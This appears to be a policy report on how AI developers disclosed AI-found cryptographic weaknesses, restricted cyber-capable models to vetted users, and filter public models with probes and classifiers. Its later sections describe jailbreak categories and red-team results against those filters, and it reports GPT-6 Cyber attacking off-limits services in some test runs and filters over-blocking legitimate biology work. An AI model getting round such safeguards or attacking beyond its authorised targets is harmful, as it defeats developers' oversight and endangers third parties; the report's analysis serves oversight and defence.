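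Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government cybersecurity bodies revealed the existence of the withheld findings in a joint statement. The NSA both protects government systems and breaks other people's codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods at once. Eight large technology companies backed the call, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), but the agency did not say which systems the discoveries affected.

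Valsorda (2026), an engineer, published a likely answer the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He compared the new guidance with the agency's standing recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods used across the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The agency was also recommending post-quantum methods in general, without insisting on its own stricter version, and he took this as a sign that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were sound.

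NIST, the agency that sets US civilian encryption standards, responded on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). But it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. It also called for re-examining earlier projections because AI and quantum computing were advancing so quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) criticised the response, pointing out that NIST named no algorithms and that its expression of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work.

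Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

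The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, in support of continued research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) favours careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers with no such interest would agree with her.

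Reports conflict on whether the companies had kept working. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. The joint statement did not mention a pause, and Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing such accounts.

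The withheld findings are a difficult case under Shevlane and Dafoe's two tests. Other people will probably make the same discoveries, since two companies had already made them separately. Defenders can protect themselves by adopting the new encryption standards, but this is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than most organisations, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Adopting the standards also doesn't protect encrypted data that has already been intercepted, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting such data to decrypt later.

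The companies' approach resembles coordinated disclosure, but much of the internet has to make the repairs that a software maker usually would. The companies warned people to move and kept the attack secret, which seems right for the first few months. But they gave no date for publishing the rest, so there is no deadline to stop people from putting off repairs.

### Between full publication and silence

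A developer can publish scores without methods. OpenAI did something close to this when it described Astra's 29-hour search for a browser attack without releasing the attack. Defenders learn from a score that the danger is real, but they can't use it to repair anything. Attackers learn roughly how much effort success takes, which may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their discovery dates in December.

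A redacted report gives defenders more information, but how well the redaction works depends on how many targets match the description. Anthropic can mention a serious flaw in "an operating system" and leave an attacker with millions of lines of code to search. But only a few public-key methods are widely used on the internet, so Valsorda could narrow down the likely target from the replacements the NSA recommended. Any advice specific enough to help defenders would probably have revealed the target.

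Developers can also tell the makers of affected products first, which works well when there are only a few. But encryption has no single maker, and early warnings tend to reach the biggest companies. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing. A small hospital had to rely on his posts, which advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and the older RSA method were affected.

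Governments can reach far more organisations than any company can, and they have the authority to make some organisations act. But the NSA also breaks codes, so telling it about a weakness in encryption gives one very capable attacker the information first. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, but only people with access to classified information could answer that. According to the Reuters story, the agency is considering rules that would give it a "first look" at any significant findings. Foreign users of the same encryption have good reason to be uneasy about such rules.

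Anthropic's handling of the lattice results is a better model. Independent experts had two weeks to examine the work and then published their own conclusions under their own name. CIRG would like companies to go further and report what they tried, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they put into each. Reports of failed attacks help defenders see which systems deserve more trust. They also save attackers from repeating the same failed attempts, but that seems a small drawback.

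### Whether outsiders can check what they are told

When a developer withholds its evidence, readers cannot tell a serious discovery from an exaggerated one. A company that sells security products gains from a reputation for dangerously capable models, and critics suspected GPT-2 and Mythos Preview of being partly publicity for that reason.

Soghoian makes a similar complaint about the December warnings. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else had to rely on hints. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes how employees posted some of these hints on social media before Anthropic published anything. After the government's announcement, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries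 more that frightened organisations will replace their encryption in a hurry and break important systems.

A defender of secrecy can reply that the public needs to know whether a claim is true, but doesn't need to see the attack to find out. A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how it works. Mythos Preview recovered working equivalents of the secret keys for two HAWK test challenges, so Anthropic could have kept the method private and proved its success by signing messages with those keys.

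A demonstration works only for attacks that someone can run. The AES attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, far too many to demonstrate, so outsiders have to examine the mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what the company claims. For discoveries of this kind, the best substitute for publication is a review by people who are independent of the developer and of intelligence agencies, and who are free to publish their verdict. CIRG reviewed the lattice papers this way. Anthropic and OpenAI named no such reviewer for the findings they withheld.

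## Access limited to vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their unpublished findings on encryption from almost everyone. A developer can be more selective with a hosted model, because it controls each customer's access separately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run trusted access schemes, which give vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. These schemes are meant to help defenders without helping attackers, which is hard when both make the same requests.

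### From application to removal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules of the company's scheme for security professionals as of December 2026. Suppose a volunteer who maintains an open-source program wants help checking whether reported flaws are real, but Claude's ordinary safeguards keep blocking the work. To apply, she needs a paid account, a government photo ID such as a passport, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. A company would also give its legal name, address and registration number, and submit one application for all its staff.

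The volunteer then describes her security work and accepts the terms. An organisation must also attest that it protects its accounts with more than a password and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key lets a program use the model without anyone signing in, so stealing a key gives the same access as stealing an account. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it refuses, she can apply again after a week.

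A user approved for Anthropic's vetted-access programme gets its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser cybersecurity safeguards, but the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, stay in place. The user can examine their own code and hunt for bugs independently under the programme's rules, but needs separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic forbids some activities for everyone in the programme, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

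By default, Anthropic keeps records of what members do with the models, and its staff review activity that automatic systems flag. The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members who serve customers without approval.

In April, Anthropic limited access to a model of this class to about 50 organisations. By December, volunteers with a passport and a paid account could apply for access to its successor.

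### Organisations that Anthropic selected

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic initially gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could start fixing important software before similar models reached the public or malicious users.

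On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries with little presence in the first, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

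Anthropic chose organisations mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But it also favours large organisations and would exclude a town's only hospital.

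New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. The June announcement doesn't list these, but Anthropic later published requirements for the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, into which it is moving Glasswing members. Organisations applying must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use, restrict outgoing network traffic, and use sign-in methods that resist phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing their login details). Existing members keep their older terms for the models they already use, so these rules are only a guide to what Anthropic required of the new members.

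Anthropic never presented Glasswing as enough. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, at least a thousand times as many as Glasswing had admitted.

### Levels of access at OpenAI

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open to individuals from the start. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company introduced it in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive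 abilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for jobs such as penetration testing. This means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

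OpenAI published two requests to show how the access levels differed. The first asked for a working demonstration of a known flaw in a popular web toolkit. The default model declined to write the attack and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system was running an affected version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

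The second request asked for a test of that attack on a live system at a given address. This time, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help the user check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it successfully on a vulnerable test service. The default model had stopped short of writing an attack.

The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview gave vetted users a model that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, not to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI warned that it would not do better on every test.

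OpenAI also tightened account security, because accounts with access to permissive models are worth stealing. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on stricter sign-in, while organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing. By October, individual members also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in.

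In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often different versions completed a set of highly sensitive requests, such as bypassing login checks or chaining several exploits.

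| Version | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For requests like these, Blue approval made almost no difference. It is useful for more ordinary defensive work that the public filters block. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said that such restrictions had kept Hugging Face's own staff from using leading models while responding to the July break-in by AI agents. He thought Daybreak Blue fixed that gap. The case suggests that strict filters can significantly hinder defenders.

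### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI built the model from Astra and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. The security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

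At launch, only a select group of Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's help pages explain that approval for Red does not include approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Programs can call the model only from networks OpenAI has approved, so a stolen key should not work from a thief's own computer. OpenAI also added identity and account checks and increased its monitoring of high-risk requests, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

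OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, but it had become stricter about who could join Red. In August it had described both tiers, Blue and Red, as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had access to Red as an exception.

Blue customers were also still waiting for most of what OpenAI had promised them with Astra. Riley reported that the company was extending early access to more organisations and individual researchers. But under the general rules, Astra's standard safeguards still applied to Blue customers, and only Red customers got fewer refusals.

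### One model in two forms

Anthropic took a different technical approach in June 2026, when it launched two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Fable 5 has filters that pass requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

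At first, only Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, an upgrade from Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Anthropic also began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of models in this class, including by business customers. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log each time a person looked at it.

With this approach, the developer doesn't have to build a second model and can vary the restrictions by subject. OpenAI instead trains a separate cyber model, which keeps that model's extra skill out of the public product. The benefit may be small, though. If Irregular is right that Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are broadly comparable, most of the dangerous skill is already in the public model, which therefore needs filters and refusals too.

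Anthropic planned to use the same approach for biology. Its programme would give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. A gene therapy researcher, for example, would not need help breaking into software. Removing only the safeguards that would block a user's work limits the damage if Anthropic misjudges that user.

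One of Anthropic's tests shows why researchers would want this access. The company asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that gene therapies use to carry their contents into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company warned that the same skill could help someone design dangerous viruses.

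In October, Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three new tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The hypothetical volunteer maintainer would be in the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that flaws are real.

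Red Team Access is for organisations that simulate attacks and write exploits. In-house teams must show that their employer has a serious security programme, for example through an independent certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic caps this tier at 75 users per organisation.

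Specialized Access is for the few teams with permission to test systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Applicants have to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and admits at most 25 users per organisation.

### Giving people results instead of the model

Some people who need a vulnerability fixed don't need direct access to a model that can exploit it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do this.

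From August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned. The scanner returned a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but customers could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

OpenAI had started a comparable programme in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes how vetted security companies could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the services they sold. The most permissive model, the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, remained much less widely available, with about 30 partners having access according to the newsletter CyberMaterial.

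This arrangement can reach many more defenders for each customer the developer vets, but it moves some of the vetting to the security company. It also doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker who has obtained someone else's code can use a list of its flaws. Anthropic is therefore cautious about products that give users more control over the model. By December it was accepting applications for services in which the security company's staff operate the model, and for defensive products whose users cannot direct it or see its raw answers, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

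### Who decides, and what they check

In April, Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people. By the end of the year their schemes looked much more alike. Both offered individuals a tier for defensive work, reserved offensive work for organisations, and required a stricter review for the most dangerous uses.

| Scheme | Who decides | Who can get in | What they check |
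|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Harm an attack could cause; the organisation's security |
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, intended work |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Organisations, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | The same, with stronger verification and access controls |
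| Defense Access | Anthropic | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of the work; organisations also attest to their security |
| Red Team Access | Anthropic | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus evidence of professional testing and stricter security |
| Specialized Access | Anthropic with the US government | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same, plus authority to test critical systems |

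These checks differ a lot in strength. A passport or a business registration is good evidence of who someone is. A description of planned work is weaker evidence of what they will do, because an applicant can write whatever the reviewer wants to read. Permission to attack a particular target is even harder to check, because it can change with every job and often depends on a private contract.

OpenAI acknowledged in May that expanding access would require more confidence about who was using the model, which systems they were targeting, and whether the work was authorised. In its own example, the user asked to test an attack on a live system and gave an address but did not mention the owner's permission, and GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool anyway. OpenAI was relying on having vetted the user beforehand.

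### Why identity does not prove intent

Even a perfect identity check confirms only who a person is when they apply, so it cannot rule out misuse by someone who gave their correct name. An honest employee may later want revenge on a former employer, or a licensed tester may be curious about a network outside the contract. A criminal can also hold a real passport and register a real company.

Identity checks are still useful because they remove anonymity. A person who has shown a company their passport has more to lose by misusing the model, and investigators have somewhere to start if that person misuses it. Bans also work better when the banned person cannot return with a new email address. These checks should deter opportunists more than they deter state agencies, which can create a plausible company and staff it.

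Developers therefore need to monitor what members do after admission, which reduces members' privacy. Security teams handle unpatched flaws and confidential code, so a developer's record of their sessions could be very damaging if it leaked. An earlier version of Anthropic's programme excluded organisations whose contracts stopped the company from keeping their data, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Some organisations that already have an exemption can now join without data retention, and Anthropic plans to let others store the records in systems they control.

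Members also worry about what else the developer might do with the data. In late October, OpenAI began telling people with personal Daybreak Blue accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some complained that OpenAI would be training a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. If he is right, the first message was badly worded, and repeated mistakes like that would weaken a scheme that depends on trust.

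Another danger is that the model attacks something it shouldn't, even though the user is honest. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher sets, then tested it by surrounding a difficult task with poorly protected services that were off limits. Without safety instructions, the model attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when the instructions were included.

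That is a large improvement, but the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the test drew on the same incident. The model may be less reliable in very different networks. The training also doesn't protect against a dishonest user, because a model that follows the user's list of targets will attack whatever that user puts on it.

Goller wants organisations to put the controls in the network where the model works, by monitoring their AI agents and dividing their systems so that a mistake in one part cannot spread. "That enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model," he told Infosecurity Magazine. This is good advice for a company worried about what its own agents might do, but it does not protect outsiders whose networks a rogue tester attacks.

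### Defenders who are left out

Critics object that these schemes protect organisations that were already well protected. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a head start for selected defenders is welcome. But he points out that these defenders' products depend on open-source projects with no corporate security budget, whose maintainers will face automated attacks once similar models become widely available. A weakness in a small shared component can affect every large company that uses it.

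The entry requirements support part of this complaint. A big bank can easily produce a security certificate and the name of its testing team. A smaller testing firm without the usual accreditations can get Red Team Access only if it has at least two certified testers, a registration at least a year old and a sample of recent work. A talented researcher working alone cannot get it.

The developers reply that small defenders have other ways to benefit. Maintainers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as individuals. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for groups securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular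 scans by its strongest models.

These are substantial offers, and they answer the objection about price fairly well, but they do less about maintainers' lack of time. The Linux Foundation reports that maintainers are under more stress than ever, partly because of a flood of bug reports, many written by AI. A free scan that finds 50 more flaws doesn't help a volunteer who has one evening a week to fix them, unless it comes with usable patches or someone to help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also states that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

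Geography is a harder problem. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries but left out most of the world. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

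A government that can order a local company to share its account could use a model licensed for defence to carry out attacks. But the country's hospitals and power stations are no less vulnerable because their government is untrustworthy, and the people who run them had no say in its conduct. Patches for widely used software will reach them eventually, whoever finds the flaws. However, nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine software that only one country uses, so that country's defenders may need a model of their own to do it.

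Giving foreign users only the model's results might be a reasonable compromise. A foreign hospital, for example, could receive patches without being able to prompt the model. The developer would still have to check that the hospital owned the code it submitted, and a determined government could submit stolen code through the hospital. The risk seems much smaller than with direct access, and in many cases small enough to be worth taking.

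### Profit and favouritism

A developer that restricts a model also decides which companies get a commercial advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, had Mythos Preview before most of their competitors. OpenAI's partner programme likewise lets chosen security companies build its models into services they sell. A rival without access may lose customers even if its own work is just as good.

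Limiting access to vetted users also benefits developers. Scarcity can make a product more attractive, and companies hoping for early access have reason to stay on good terms with the developer and perhaps to withhold criticism.

However, a developer that restricts access loses sales. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to every business that wanted it, but it limited the model to a few dozen organisations and subsidised their use. Its launch partners included Google, which makes rival models, so Anthropic was not simply using the scheme to keep competitors behind. Choosing large firms also made sense for safety, because their products protect so many people.

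A company may restrict a model for good reasons and still profit from choosing who gets it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive contributed. Published criteria help them judge, and both companies now publish more about how they assess applicants than they did in April. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

The company still judges whether applicants meet its own criteria. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic will also decide the new application. An independent body could hear appeals, or at least publish figures on who applies and who gets in, by country and size. These figures would show whether small defenders were getting access, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

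## Filters and monitoring on models open to the public

A developer knows much less about the users of a model's public version than about those in its vetted-access schemes. It can still sell the public a very capable model if it can recognise dangerous requests and withhold the model's best answers to them. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026.

Fable 5, the model sold to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, the version for approved users, so it has the same dangerous skills. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 with its filters off wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests but relies mainly on the filters to keep the public from using this skill.

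### How Fable 5 handles a request

When a user asks Fable 5 to write an attack on a browser, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise misuse. The classifier combines the probe's result with its own and either blocks the exchange or lets it continue.

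When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic's own apps send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user of the switch. By default, a program that calls Fable 5 directly receives a refusal with a category attached, but its developer can turn on the automatic switch.

Opus 4.8 is still a strong model, so someone with an innocent question usually gets a useful answer. An attacker loses a lot of capability, because Opus 4.8 wrote a full exploit in only 8.8% of its attempts on the Firefox test. Opus 4.8 was also already on sale to the public, so if the filter catches every dangerous request, Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they could not already get.

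The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and the building of new frontier language models. The last filter annoyed some AI developers. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised that filter so that it also sends requests to an Opus model.

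Anthropic reported at launch that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected some users far more than others. Fable 5 initially handed most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so a biologist lost the stronger model for much of the working day, while a novelist might never have noticed the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

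Anthropic keeps exchanges with models of this class for 30 days, whether or not a filter flagged them, even when customers reach the model through another company's cloud service. It promises to delete them after that in almost all cases. The records let Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests, which a filter checking one conversation could miss. They also help it find harmless requests that the filters blocked by mistake.

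### What the filters should block

Much cybersecurity work is useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorts it into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for evading antivirus software. High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and testing a company's defences by attacking them, which professionals do every day with permission. Fable 5 should block both of these categories, the second because Anthropic can't yet tell which members of the public have permission.

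The filters should let through benign requests, such as debugging, installing patches and investigating a break-in. Low-risk dual uses, such as listing the publicly reachable computers on a network, are mainly defensive, but the filters deliberately block a large fraction of them. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, the filters should still block a dangerous one that looks slightly safer than it is.

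Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, since defenders need to fix those, but it wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. This rule is sensible but difficult for a filter to apply. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the set of flaws that other models can find grows with every release.

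### Why most flagged requests are innocent

A filter can flag an innocent request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Even if it rarely makes either mistake, most of the requests it flags will be innocent when harmful requests are very rare.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It stops 95 harmful requests and misses five, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,094 requests it flags, fewer than one in a hundred are harmful.

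If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*, and catching every harmful request would barely improve it.

| Illustrative filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
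|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of innocent requests | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Wider safety margin, flags 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| First filter plus a second check | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

The wider margin in this example stops four more harmful requests and inconveniences about 40,000 more innocent users. It is probably justified if one of those four requests came from someone trying to design a virus, but it isn't if all four were for an exploit that several other models would have written.

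The last row shows why a developer might put a classifier behind a probe, as Anthropic does. In the example, the second check runs only on the 10,094 flagged requests, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and clearing 99% of the innocent ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, but five more harmful requests are missed. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because they may well misclassify the same requests.

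The less reliable a flag is, the milder the developer's response should be. Sending a request to a weaker model does little harm if the flag was wrong, so Anthropic can use a filter that makes many such mistakes. If a company banned every account flagged by the first filter in the table, it would ban about 105 innocent users for each attacker.

Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 show how a developer can reduce false positives over time. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Harmful and legitimate biology research can look very similar. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components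 of snake venom.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms without being switched, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous requests. The company gives no figure for how many the classifier misses, so readers can't tell whether the update reduced safety.

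### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests in the safety margin, which are probably innocent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as help with one kind of attack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker can move from task to task without finding a new jailbreak.

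Anthropic expects to see many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and thinks that ruling out universal ones is probably impossible. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. According to the system card, Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

The tests before launch broadly support that estimate. According to the launch announcement, a bug bounty that rewarded outsiders for breaking the safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. That result is less impressive because the system card shows that most of those hours went into a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar filters. About 100,000 attempts in that contest produced two jailbreaks, both for single tasks at the simpler end of the set. The private contest against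 Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

Contestants also lacked some of a real attacker's advantages, as Anthropic acknowledges. They could not call the model from their own programs, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards.

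The UK's AISI made more progress than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks, in which the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. AISI called these results interim and warned against using the time they took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to a new setting.

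Anthropic released the model while AISI was still testing. Anthropic had already decided that its safeguards were robust enough for general release, and no later result in its published account contradicts this. But government experts had made steady progress for two or three days and were working on an improved attack, which was a good reason to wait until the test ended.

Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a single strategy that got Opus 4.8, whose filters were very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The team had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the final one. It also spent about five days searching for a universal jailbreak and found none. A skilled team can therefore get some prohibited help from such a system within a week, though probably not everything it wants. The time required would deter most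 opportunists, but a state agency could easily commit it.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, someone announced a jailbreak of it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real. Disputes like this are hard to settle because the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Companies need one to decide what to fix first, as do governments to decide when to step in.

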